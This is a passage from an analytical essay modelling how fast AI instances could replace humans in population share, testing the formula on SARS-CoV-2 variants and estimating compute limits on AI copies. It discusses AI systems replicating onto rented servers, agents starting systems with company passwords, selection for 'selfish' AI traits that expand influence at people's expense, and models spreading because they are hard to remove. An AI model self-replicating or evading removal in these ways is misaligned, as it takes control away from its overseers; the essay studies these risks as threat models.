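Another difficulty is that the three-hour row describes two populations that both reproduce every three hours, such as two competing groups of AI systems. Human numbers barely change in 58 days, so in a comparison between humans and AI systems, the growth-rate difference is almost the same as the AI population's growth rate. The time is still 58 days, but the 2% is now the AI population's net growth every three hours. Whether an AI population could sustain that growth is a separate question from whether it has a slight advantage over people, and we can't infer the answer from a small difference between two hominin death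 rates.

Short generations also speed up decline. Blanquart and colleagues found that a variant with a shorter average generation time than its rival, but the same number of new infections per case, gains on the rival in a growing epidemic and loses ground in a shrinking one. A population that loses 2% per generation halves in about 34 generations, which is roughly 860 years for people with 25-year generations and a little over four days for AI systems with three-hour generations.

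### Testing the formula on virus variants

SARS-CoV-2 variants are a good test of the formula. They multiply quickly, the outcome of each replacement is known, and laboratories sequenced enough samples to track each variant's share from week to week. A viral generation is the time between a person's infection and the infections they cause.

The Delta variant replaced Alpha and several less common variants in 2021. *Genomic reconstruction of the SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England* (Vöhringer, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) estimated from 281,178 viral genomes collected in England that Delta grew 59% more than Alpha per 5.1 days, a period treated as approximately one generation in the paper. The growth-rate difference is ln 1.59 ÷ 5.1, or 0.091 per day. The formula predicts a rise from 1% to 99% in 101 days, or about 20 generations.

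The English estimate came from watching Delta take over in England, so it is better to take the observed time from another country. In the United States, Delta took 18 weeks, or 126 days, to rise from 1% to 99%, according to *Genomic Surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 Variants* (Lambrou, Shirk and colleagues, 2022). The predicted time was 20% too short, and most of the error came at the end of the rise, as the table shows.

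| Variant and place | Growth-rate difference per day | Change in share | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta, United States | 0.091, measured in England | 1% to 50% | 51 days | 8 weeks (56 days) |
| Delta, United States | 0.091, measured in England | 1% to 95% | 83 days | 13 weeks (91 days) |
| Delta, United States | 0.091, measured in England | 1% to 99% | 101 days | 18 weeks (126 days) |
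| Omicron, United States | 0.217, from its initial doubling time | 1% to 50% | 21 days | 2 weeks (14 days) |
| Omicron, United States | 0.217, from its initial doubling time | 1% to 99% | 42 days | 6 weeks (42 days) |

The observed times come from weekly data and can be wrong by several days. The Omicron rows are a weaker test than the Delta rows, because Lambrou and colleagues took the initial doubling time of 3.2 days from the same American surveillance data. The exact match at 99% is partly luck. If the growth-rate difference were constant, a variant would take as long to go from 1% to 50% as from 50% to 99%. Omicron took two weeks for the first half and four for the second, so its advantage must have fallen.

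A forecast is a stricter test. In January 2021, *Emergence of SARS-CoV-2 B.1.1.7 Lineage* (Galloway, Paul and colleagues, 2021) assumed that Alpha caused 0.5% of American infections and that each case led to 1.5 times as many new infections as a case of existing variants. The model, which also included immunity, predicted that Alpha would become predominant in March. *Genomic Surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 Variants Circulating in the United States* (Paul, France and colleagues, 2021) later put Alpha's share at 44.6% for 14–27 March and 59.5% for the following two weeks, so it passed half around the last week of March.

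With a generation of 5.1 days, the simple formula gives a date of about 8 March, more than two weeks too early. Part of the error comes from the starting share. Paul and colleagues estimated that share at 0.2% for the turn of the year, and using their figure moves the predicted date to mid-March.

The English data also show that a variant can gain share rapidly while measures that affect all variants are bringing it under control. During the lockdown of November 2020, Alpha grew while the other variants shrank in 78% of local authorities. In the stricter lockdown that began in January, Alpha shrank too, from a peak of about 50,000 new cases a day to 2,750 by 1 April, a fall of about 95%. Its main predecessor fell to fewer than ten cases a day, and Alpha by then accounted for nearly all new cases.

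### How much an edge can change within weeks

Omicron's replacement of Delta in England is the clearest case of an advantage that shrank over time. *Dynamics of competing SARS-CoV-2 variants during the Omicron epidemic in England* (Eales, de Oliveira Martins and colleagues, 2022) used tests from random samples of the population, which avoids the bias of counting only people who seek a test. It estimated an average growth-rate difference of 0.21 per day, but the difference fell from 0.37 on 3 December to 0.11 on 8 January. Omicron's share would take 25 days to rise from 1% to 99% at a constant 0.37, and 84 days at a constant 0.11.

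*The rapid replacement of the Delta variant by Omicron (B.1.1.529) in England* (Paton, Overton and Ward, 2022) also found that no single rate could describe the replacement. It estimated that Omicron's advantage fell by 54% between 14 and 15 December, while Eales and colleagues describe a steady decline. Paton and colleagues suspect a change in people's behaviour, because the drop came at the same time in every region even though Omicron already caused 78% of cases in London and only 23% in the North East. Eales and colleagues point to Omicron's shorter generation time and its early spread among young, socially active people. Neither analysis can establish the cause, but both show that an edge measured in the first days of a replacement may be two or three times too large for the rest of it.

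These tests support the formula when researchers have measured the growth-rate difference per day. They don't test whether the edge per generation stays the same when generations get shorter. Virus researchers normally measure the advantage per day, then multiply it by an assumed generation time to convert it to an advantage per generation, as *Analyzing and Modeling the Spread of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron Lineages BA.1 and BA.2* does for France.

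That conversion can introduce large errors. People may call either growth per generation or infections per case a per-generation advantage, but they are different quantities. Blanquart and colleagues estimated that a case of Delta led to 140% more infections than a case of Alpha, with a similar generation time. They assumed an average generation time of 6.5 days for earlier strains. If Delta had grown by 140% relative to Alpha every 6.5 days, its share would have risen from 1% to 99% in 68 days, about half the time it took in the United States.

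The viral edges were also far larger than the 2% in the worked example. With a five-day generation, a 2% edge would need 6.4 years to do what Delta did in 18 weeks. Those replacements could happen within months because the variants both reproduced quickly and had an advantage of around 50% per generation.

### When the favoured population starts with one member

The formula assumes smooth growth, which works for large numbers. A population with only a few members can die out by chance even if it has an edge. *Fixation probability of a beneficial mutation conferring decreased generation time* describes how chance usually dominates while carriers of a favoured mutation are rare, and how growth becomes predictable once there are enough of them.

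The statistician Ronald Fisher worked out how to calculate the risk. His 1922 paper *On the dominance ratio* explains that he could treat each line of descent separately, because carriers of a new type hardly affect one another while they are very rare. In a population of constant size, an ordinary member leaves one successor on average and a member with a 2% edge leaves 1.02, but many members of both kinds leave none.

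Let p be the probability that a founder's line survives indefinitely. The line ends only if the lines of all the founder's successors end. If the number of successors varies as it does for random, independent events (a Poisson distribution), then 1 − p = e^(−1.02p). The nonzero solution is p = 0.039, so a single founder with a 2% edge has only about a 4% chance of establishing a lasting line.

Haldane's approximation is a shortcut for this calculation. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives the chance of survival as 2s ÷ ρ², where s is the edge per generation and ρ² is the variance in the number of successors, which is about 1 in the standard case. If a few members leave many successors and most leave none, the variance is higher and the chance of survival is lower. With a 2% edge, raising the variance from 1 to 5 reduces that chance from 4% to 0.8%.

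The approximation requires a small edge. For Delta's 59% edge, it would give a probability of 118%, while the exact equation gives 64%. The total population must also be large and constant. *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes* explains that one set of proofs for populations of constant size covers edges that are large compared with 1/N, where N is the number of members. With 50 members, 1/N is 2%, which is also the probability that a founder with no edge would take over by chance.

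If the whole population grows by 10% per generation, a founder with a 2% edge leaves 1.12 successors on average, and its line survives about 21% of the time. If the population shrinks by 3% per generation, the average falls to 0.99 and the line is certain to die out, despite the edge.

Additional founders quickly reduce the risk. If each has a 4% chance, 17 founders give an even chance that at least one line lasts, and 100 give a 98% chance. In the worked example, a starting share of 1% is 100 founders in a total of 10,000, so luck hardly matters. In a total of 100 it is one founder, and replacement probably never begins. Vöhringer and colleagues estimate that Delta arrived in England about 23 separate times, which gave it many chances.

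An operator with enough hardware can start 100 AI instances as easily as one, but the 98% figure holds only if their lines fail independently. If all 100 run on one rented account, they all end when the provider closes it, so they count as a single founder in this calculation.

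## Choosing the AI counterpart of an individual, a birth and a generation

To apply the replacement formula to AI systems, we have to choose a unit to count, then decide when it begins, when it ends and what its successors inherit. The right unit depends on the question. A hundred AI instances running on one rented account count as a single founder when we estimate whether their line will survive, but as 100 workers when we estimate how much they can do. This problem rarely arises with human populations, because the same person both works and has children.

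### One fleet counted in four ways

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that roughly 10,000 agents worked on it at the same time. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a code editor, and it may hand parts of the task to sub-agents. The agents reached the proposed solution in about 88 hours, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

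Ten thousand agents can share fewer than 10,000 running copies of the model, because one instance can serve many agents at once. Suppose each instance serves 50 agents, one controlling agent directs each group of 100, and the operator keeps the weights on the disks of 1,000 servers. Suppose also that human mathematicians would need 40,000 hours of work to write the same proof in Lean. About 2,350 mathematicians would have to work simultaneously to finish it in 17 hours.

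| Unit | Count | Effect of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the weights | 1,000 | Large wherever people store the file, even if nobody runs it |
| Instance | 200 | Tracks the hardware in use but hides how many tasks each instance handles |
| Agent with its sub-agents | 100 | Small when one controller directs many helpers |
| Human-equivalent | 2,350 for writing the proof in Lean | Large for tasks that AI does quickly, zero for tasks it can't do |

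This choice changes the starting ratio in the replacement formula. With a growth-rate difference of 2% per generation, starting from 100 controllers instead of 10,000 separate agents adds about 233 generations, roughly half the 464 in the earlier example. The choice leaves the growth rate unchanged only if the counts of the different units stay in proportion. If the operator runs 100 agents on each instance instead of 50, the number of agents doubles while the number of instances stays the same. Copying the file to another 1,000 servers doubles the number of copies but doesn't increase the work done.

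### What makes a unit active

None of these counts measures the number of active units in the fleet, which are systems that can help add others. Crawley and Tanaka also specify each unit's configuration, including its model, tools, resource budget and way of recording memory. If none of OpenAI's agents could help bring another such system into operation, the fleet had no active units, regardless of its mathematical ability.

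The definition leaves out copied weights because a copied file adds to later growth only if it results in another working system. Crawley and Tanaka draw on earlier models of botnets, or networks of hijacked computers, which distinguish a machine that an attacker has broken into from one that has joined the network. Similarly, some tests of AI replication check whether the new system can repeat the replication task. Exponential growth depends on the new systems also replicating. If 100 units each start one system that cannot start any others, the population grows by 100 and then stops growing.

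A unit can also join by recruitment, when members of the population persuade or direct an already running system to take part. Unlike a human birth, recruitment enlarges the population without copying anything, and the recruit may run a different model from the system that recruited it. Crawley and Tanaka avoid this complication by assuming that the mix of configurations stays fixed as the population grows.

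Whether a unit is active also depends on its circumstances. An agent with a company's cloud password and a budget may be able to start another system on Monday but not on Tuesday, after the company changes the password. A count of active units therefore needs a date and a description of what the systems are allowed to do.

### How long an AI generation lasts

The generation time of an AI population is the time until a new copy can produce another. It consists of the time needed to move the weights, obtain hardware, start the system, and give it the means to produce a successor.

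DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, which a Chinese company released in August 2026, is a useful example because anyone can download it. Willison (2026) reports in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* that its weights take up 893 gigabytes. Downloading them takes about two hours at one gigabit per second, the speed of a fast home connection, or 12 minutes at ten times that speed. DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash is 160 gigabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *DeepSeek V4*, and would take 21 minutes on the home connection.

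The hardware must hold the whole file, even though the model uses only 49 billion of its 1.65 trillion parameters at each step (NVIDIA, 2026). A compressed version of the earlier V4-Pro, made with NVIDIA software, ran successfully on four NVIDIA GB300 chips, according to its model card. An operator with four idle chips can start at once, but anyone else must first find and pay for them.

Start-up time depends more on file size than on the number of parameters. *Breaking the Ice* (2026) found that the time needed to load weights rises in proportion to the number of parameters and the precision with which each is stored. Yuan and colleagues' measurements included Llama-3.1-405B, which has a quarter as many parameters as V4 Pro but stores each in 16 bits, for a total of about 810 gigabytes. Their figure of around 300 seconds for the largest models is therefore a reasonable estimate for V4 Pro.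 Yuan and colleagues' software shortened start-up by a factor of up to 7.2.

Much shorter start-up times can mislead if they measure restarts on the same server. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a first start took 138 seconds from local storage and 201 seconds from a shared network drive, but a restart on the same server took 11 seconds because the weights were still in memory. Such a restart usually replaces an instance that has just stopped. For the population to grow, the next instance generally needs another machine, which requires a slow first start.

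The last part, giving the new system the means to produce a successor, can take the longest. Suppose a server rents for $20 an hour and the provider requires a week's rent, $3,360, in advance. A system that earns $30 an hour has $10 left after paying for its own server, so it needs 14 days to save the advance rent for a second. The table compares this case with one in which the operator has an idle server in the same data centre. The times for finding a server and setting up tools are assumptions, as is the data-centre transfer speed of 10 gigabytes per second.

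| Stage | Idle server in the same data centre | Server that the system must rent |
|---|---|---|
| Moving 893 gigabytes | 1.5 minutes | 2 hours |
| Obtaining hardware | None | 1 day |
| Starting the system | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Becoming able to produce another | 10 minutes, for tools and passwords | 14 days, to save the deposit |
| Total | About 17 minutes | About 15 days |

The second of these generation times is about 1,300 times as long as the first, although the model is the same. Making the file transfer instantaneous would shorten the generation time in the rented case by less than 1%.

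An AI generation can last as long as a human one. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) imagines people and AI devices reproducing together, with programs passing from the parents' devices to those assigned to their children. The copying would take seconds, but each new AI generation would begin only when a child was born.

Generation time is also a weaker guide to growth for AI than for people. A woman has only a few children, so human numbers cannot rise a hundredfold in one generation. An operator can start 100 instances from one file at once if 100 servers are free, but none if no servers are free. The supply of hardware therefore sets the growth rate, and generation time sets only the delay before new instances can begin work.

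### When an AI system dies

The loss rate already covers shutdowns, revoked access and exhausted budgets. A developer can also end a system by replacing its model with a newer one.

Stopping an AI system whose weights are saved is closer to dormancy than to death, because the system can usually run again. When a crash stops a model, the operator starts a new instance from the stored weights, as Yuan and colleagues describe. The new instance has the same abilities as the old one but lacks anything that existed only in the old one's working memory, such as a half-finished proof. If the operator had also saved that information, little is lost besides time.

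Restarting stopped systems complicates the loss rate. If a company runs 1,000 active units by day, stops 600 every evening and restarts them every morning, its loss rate is 60% per day. Without replacements, that rate would leave fewer than two units after a week, but the morning restarts replace every loss, so the population isn't shrinking. We can count each stop as a death and each restart as a birth, or count stopped systems as dormant members of the population, but mixing the two methods produces a false decline or false growth.

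Extinction is also less final for an AI population. In the hominin models, a population that reaches zero stays there unless migrants arrive. An AI population with no running members can return as long as one copy of the weights survives and someone has the hardware and wants to run it. If thousands of people have downloaded a model, deleting every copy is probably impossible, so lasting extinction would depend on keeping the copies from running.

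Replacing a model with a newer one can count as a death or an update, depending on which populations are being compared. If a company changes the model on 200 instances overnight, the old model loses 200 members and the new one gains 200, which is a complete replacement in a contest between the two models. In a comparison between humans and AI systems, the AI population stays the same size, though its abilities may have changed.

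### What the offspring inherit

A demographic edge builds up over generations only if offspring inherit whatever causes it. The Price equation, which Harris (2026) uses in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, makes this condition exact:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) + E[w(z′ − z)]

Here z is a parent's trait, z′ is the average trait of its offspring, and w is the parent's number of offspring divided by the population average. Cov is the covariance, which measures whether parents with more of the trait leave more offspring, and E is an average over all parents. The first term is the effect of selection. The second is the change between parents and offspring, which is zero if offspring are exact copies.

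Suppose half the systems in a population have a trait that gives them 2% more offspring per generation. Selection raises their share from 50% to about 50.5% in one generation. If a developer then decides that exactly half of every new generation will have the trait, that decision cancels the gain and the share stays at 50%. Small copying errors can also stop a rare trait from spreading. If 2% of the carriers' offspring lack the trait, the number of carriers relative to the rest of the population is multiplied each generation by 1.02 × 0.98, or 0.9996, so the trait no longer spreads.

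Instances of one model pass the inheritance test almost perfectly because they run from the same file. For the same reason, selection can act on almost nothing except differences in their instructions, tools and saved memory. Successive versions of a model differ much more, but developers usually decide what the next version will be like. The number of copies of the old version may influence that decision through sales, but it does not pass on the old version's traits.

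Harris considers what happens if AI systems design their own successors while people still decide which ones get compute. A successor might then have little in common with its parent. In his model, the population's average reproductive success need not rise and can even fall towards zero. It rises to the highest reachable level if reproductive success has an upper limit and every system has at least a fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, one whose descendants remain like itself. Computers copy files exactly, so the second condition is technically easy to meet, but people who control the compute could refuse to run the locked copies.

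Developers can also change a whole population without waiting for selection. Lo and Zhao compare evolution by selection alone with evolution in which individuals pass on what they have learned. In their model, selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the better-adapted type starts out rare. With inherited learning, the time no longer depends on how rare that type is, because every lineage can improve. Adaptation is faster still when systems also generate and test several variants of themselves, provided that learning works well enough. These results are theorems about a simplified population whose members choose between two actions, so they can't show how fast real AI systems would adapt. But they show why a model of slow replacement over 464 generations may not fit a trait that a developer can add to every instance in one update.

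Researchers disagree about whether selection among AI systems already resembles natural selection. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that it does. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on that work, argues that competition will favour AI systems with "selfish" traits, which expand the systems' influence at people's expense. For instance, a system could gain influence by helping its developers build more capable successors that people understand less well.

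In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry replies that AI systems are more like domesticated animals, because people choose which ones to reproduce and mostly want obedient ones. He applies this even to the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system in which coding agents modify themselves. The agents that produce successors are largely those that score well on programming tests that people chose.

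In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels take a position between these two. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control weakens. They expect AI that can evolve in the Darwinian sense to emerge soon. They object to Boudry's comparison with farm animals because many users can copy and modify openly available models, each selecting for something different. Boudry answers that many breeders are still breeders, and that thousands of people with different tastes produced today's dog breeds.

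Boudry's answer works when users choose deliberately, but a model could also spread without anyone choosing it, because it is hard to detect or remove. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add that breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic faults. They also concede that the self-copying seen in AI systems so far is "not yet a consequence of evolution". In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to have a measurable test for when a deployed system has become able to evolve. Such a test would help decide whether a given case belongs to the breeders or the ecosystem.

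The safest assumption for the replacement formula at present is that an edge lasts only as long as the model version that has it. DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026 and its successor less than four months later. A replacement driven by the 2% edge in the earlier example could finish in that time if generations lasted three hours, but if they lasted five days, many new versions would probably arrive first.

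### Converting AI systems into people

The figure of 2,350 human-equivalents for OpenAI's fleet assumed people who work without a break. An employee with a 40-hour week works about four hours in an average 17-hour period, so matching the fleet would take about 9,900 employees. Neither figure applies to the earlier 88 hours of searching, because nobody had solved the problem and there is no human working time to compare with the fleet's.

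Low reliability can cancel an advantage in speed. Suppose an agent does an hour-long job in six minutes but gets it right only half the time. If a computer can check each attempt in almost no time, as Lean does with proofs, the agent produces a correct result every 12 minutes on average and does the work of five people. If a person has to spend 30 minutes checking each attempt, each correct result takes an hour of human time on average, so the agent saves no labour compared with doing the job by hand.

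The conversion from agents to human equivalents also depends on the number of agents. Ten thousand agents working on separate jobs may do 10,000 times as much as one, but agents working on the same problem often repeat one another's work. Crawley and Tanaka cite a study of software tasks in which the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024, so going from 512 agents to 1,024 would improve the success rate about as much as going from one to two. Multiplying one agent's human equivalent by the number of agents would greatly overstate what agents working on the same problem can do.

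A human-equivalent figure therefore applies only to the task used to measure it. An agent that does the work of five programmers may be unable to do the electrical work needed to install another server.

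## How fast AI populations grow when computing hardware is the limit

If every instance of an AI model started another one every three hours, a single instance would become 1,048,576 after 20 doublings, which would take 60 hours. But the operator would need enough idle hardware to run them all. If it had only that much, the population would stop growing until the operator installed more hardware or found a way to run more instances on the same machines.

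Growth therefore has two phases. In the first, copies fill the existing hardware, and copying speed determines how long this takes. In the second, hardware sets the carrying capacity, as game and plants did for the people in the valley, but companies keep raising that capacity. If they triple it every year, the population's doubling time is about 7.6 months, roughly 1,800 times as long as three hours.

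Faster copying makes almost no difference in the second phase. If starting a new instance took three minutes instead of three hours, the first phase would end after one hour instead of 60. A year later, the population would be the same size either way.

The first phase can begin again whenever the carrying capacity rises well above the population. If a software update halves the compute each instance needs, hardware that held a million instances has room for two million, and the population fills it in three hours. Likewise, an operator who stops all million instances for a month but keeps the weights and the servers can restart with one instance and have a million again 60 hours later. A gap in chip purchases has a more lasting effect. If the operator buys no chips for a year and then resumes its old rate of growth, the population stays a year behind its earlier path.

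### Dividing the compute by the needs of one instance

In the second phase, the largest possible population is:

instances = compute available for running models ÷ compute per instance

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, measures compute in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that can in theory do 1,979 trillion 8-bit calculations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Installation takes time, so probably only 12 to 16 million were in operation.

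The total computing power of AI chips sold tripled during 2025, and growth has since slowed a little. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI finds no statistically significant evidence of a further slowdown. At 2.6-fold growth, 31 to 42 million H100-equivalents would be in operation at the end of 2026.

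Only part of this hardware runs the kind of AI system that matters here. Developers use some of it to train new models, and companies such as Meta use a large share to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Nobody outside the companies knows the exact split.

Compute per instance is harder to estimate than total compute, partly because memory often limits the number of agents before processing speed does. A server needs to hold only one copy of the model's weights for all its agents, but each agent needs separate memory for its current work. Suppose a server has 1,000 gigabytes of memory, the weights take up 800, and each agent needs four. The remaining 200 gigabytes are enough for 50 agents. Doubling the server's memory would leave 1,200 gigabytes after loading the weights, enough for 300 agents, or six times as many.

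This helps explain how the capacity for running agents can grow faster than compute. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year when compute grew 2.6-fold, which implies that each unit of compute supported nearly 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* listed an estimate of how many AI agents could run at once, based on the supply of fast memory for AI chips. By this estimate, the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents using frontier models, the most capable available, or billions using efficient open models. The choice of model therefore affects the number of agents more than any uncertainty about the number of chips does.

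The estimate for frontier models also gives a rough figure for compute per agent. If total compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, companies will have bought about 135 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, or between 0.8 and 4 for each agent in the estimate. If half of the hardware in operation at the end of 2026 ran frontier agents, it could run about 4 to 26 million of them, which would be at most 0.3% of the combined total of people and agents.

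### From hundreds of millions of copies to millions

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a much larger estimate in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He imagined an AI system that could do any intellectual work a person can do remotely from a computer. He calculated that whoever trained the first such system could use the computing power used to train it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

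His figures came from a report in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated AI's compute needs from comparisons with biology. He assumed that training would take 10^30 calculations and that running one copy would take 10^14 per second. The compute used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. He chose values suited to AI arriving early, around 2036, and noted that the report's central assumptions would give even more copies.

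Sixteen million H100-equivalents, the upper estimate for the hardware in operation at the end of 2025, would need a full year at their theoretical maximum speed to do the 10^30 calculations. Karnofsky's estimate therefore assumes that all the world's AI chips at that date would run his hypothetical system. It is best read as a calculation about a possible future system, made before anyone could measure how much computation an AI agent uses.

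The main objection is that the number of instances depends on how much more compute it takes to train a model than to run it. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training uses about three times as much compute per token as running the model, because it also involves calculating how to change the weights. The compute used to train a model on 30 trillion tokens could therefore process about 90 trillion tokens afterwards. An instance that writes 50 tokens per second without a break produces about 1.6 billion a year, so that compute could run about 57,000 instances for a year.

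To get 300 million instances at that speed, the developer would have needed about 160 quadrillion training tokens, over 5,000 times as many. The gap can also widen without more human text, because developers now use a lot of compute to train models by having them try tasks many times and reinforcing the successful attempts. A developer can also run copies on more hardware than it used for training. The objection shows that hundreds of millions of copies don't follow automatically from training one capable system, but it doesn't set an upper limit on the number.

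The numbers are much smaller for an actual model. *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 in parallel, each producing ten words per second.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects the resources used to train a future "powerful AI" to be enough to run millions of instances of it, which he says matches the projected size of computing clusters by about 2027. Each instance would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although slow software or physical equipment could hold it back. Three million instances at 100 times human speed would do as much work in a year as Karnofsky's 300 million at human speed, so the two estimates differ less in output than in headcount. Amodei also asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses, a number he uses for a thought experiment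 and doesn't calculate.

Much of the disagreement between estimates comes from how they define one worker. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) compared the tokens that OpenAI's models could process in a day with the amount a person reads, thinks and writes, and got about 7 million digital workers. When they instead used an estimate of the calculations done by a human brain, they got about 100,000. The article's abstract mentions tens of millions. The token-based count covers only tasks that the models can already do.

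The *Compute Forecast* from the AI 2027 project predicts that at the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million AI copies at 50 times human speed on 6% of its compute. All of its compute could therefore run about 17 million copies at the same speed, but that would leave none for training or experiments.

| Estimate | Hardware used | Copies at one time | Speed of each copy |
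|---|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes | Compute for training the first human-level system | About 300 million, if they run for a year | Human |
| *Counting AGIs*, quoted estimate for GPT-4 | OpenAI's chips | About 300,000 | Ten words per second |
| Denain and colleagues, from tokens | OpenAI's compute for running models | About 7 million | Human, on tasks AI can do |
| Denain and colleagues, from the brain | OpenAI's compute for running models | About 100,000 | Human |
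| AI 2027 | 6% of a leading company's compute in late 2027 | About 1 million | 50 times human |
| Amodei | Compute for training a future powerful AI | Millions | 10 to 100 times human |
| Epoch AI, frontier models | Memory shipped through 2027 | 33 to 171 million | Not converted to human speed |

The estimates for 2027 allow for millions or tens of millions of capable agents, and possibly more than 100 million. Using one of these figures in the replacement formula requires keeping the same unit throughout. Starting with AI 2027's million copies and later counting each as 50 human-equivalents would add a false 50-fold increase.

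### From 1% to 99% at recent growth rates

Suppose the number of AI instances triples every year while the human population grows by 1%. The difference in growth rates is ln 3 − ln 1.01, or 1.09 per year. For AI to go from 1% to 99% of the combined population, the ratio of instances to people must rise 9,801-fold, which takes ln 9,801 ÷ 1.09, or about 8.4 years. If the human population did not grow at all, replacement would take only four weeks less.

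With 8 billion people at the start, a 1% AI share is about 81 million instances. Some estimates for 2027 reach that number, but only as an upper limit on what the hardware could run. At the end there would be 8.7 billion people and about 860 billion instances.

The result depends on the growth rate, and the available data support several rates. The fastest case below assumes that instances stay at the same level of ability while becoming cheaper to run. Based on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold per year since 2023. If spending on running models also grew by 70% a year, the number of instances would rise 22-fold a year.

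| Yearly growth in instances | Assumption behind it | Time from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold | Compute grows at its recent rate, and each instance needs as much as before | 9.7 years |
| 3-fold | Compute grows as fast as in 2025, and each instance needs as much as before | 8.4 years |
| 4.6-fold | Capacity for running agents grows at its recent rate | 6.1 years |
| 22-fold | Ability stays fixed, the price falls 13-fold, and spending grows by 70% | 3.0 years |

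All four growth-rate differences are far larger than those in the hominin models. In Flores's model, modern humans' death rate is lower than Neanderthals' by 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points per year. Tripling every year gives a difference of 109 percentage points, which is between 5,000 and 11,000 times as large. The Neanderthal result about tiny edges isn't needed here, because a population that triples every year will clearly outnumber one that grows by 1%, although it is uncertain how long the tripling can last.

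Electricity is one obstacle. OpenAI's data centres had a power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that their hardware was equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. That is about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide would need about 22 gigawatts. OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing power grew about fourfold a year, so each watt supported about a third more compute than the year before. If efficiency improved at the same pace worldwide, tripling the world's compute every year would take about 2.25 times as much power each year.

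After a little over six years, AI hardware would need as much electricity as the world generates now, about 3.5 terawatts on average, but the replacement in the example takes 8.4 years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives a lower figure for power, more than 10 gigawatts for 15 million H100-equivalents, but it leaves out cooling and other overheads. Starting from that figure would delay reaching that level by less than a year. Power use has kept up so far. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for the power capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3-fold a year.

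Money sets a similar limit. Epoch AI expects investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their investment by about 70% a year. If all AI investment grew at that rate for 8.4 years, it would reach about $86 trillion a year, most of what the world economy currently produces. Epoch AI concludes that the leading developers cannot keep quadrupling their compute for long unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

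Growth would slow gradually if investment stopped rising, because old chips keep working. Suppose companies have 50 million H100-equivalents, add another 30 million every year, and none wear out. Their compute grows by 60% in the first year, 38% in the second and 27% in the third. A replacement time based on constant tripling would soon be far too short.

A population of 860 billion instances would therefore depend mainly on efficiency. If each instance needed as much power as one H100-equivalent does now, they would use about 270 times the world's current electricity supply. If power use per instance fell 13-fold a year, as prices have, it would fall 270-fold in a little over two years. But prices are an imperfect guide to power use, because they also fall when chips become cheaper or sellers accept smaller profits. Developers may also use the savings to run larger models, which would make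 the population more capable but not much more numerous.

Karnofsky expected a large population of AIs to speed this up by researching how to run more copies on the same hardware. He expected the additional copies to do more research, making the number of AIs grow explosively. If that happened, the second phase could be much faster than any row in the table. But a report listed by Epoch AI in July 2026 argues that the difficulty of dividing up a problem and combining the results might hold back even millions of automated researchers. The strength of Karnofsky's argument therefore depends on how well AI research can be done in parallel, which nobody has measured at that scale.

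Operators also need a reason to run so many instances. In the headline of its October estimate, Epoch AI asks whether there is work for hundreds of millions of agents. Hardware currently seems to be the tighter limit. Demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply in the spring of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% that year. If demand fell below capacity, operators would leave chips idle or buy fewer, and the formula would give a possible population well above the actual one.

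### Who decides how many copies run

Human births depend on the decisions of billions of people, but a few companies make most of the decisions that create new AI instances because they own the hardware. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from such companies, so their contracts and budgets limit how many instances they can run.

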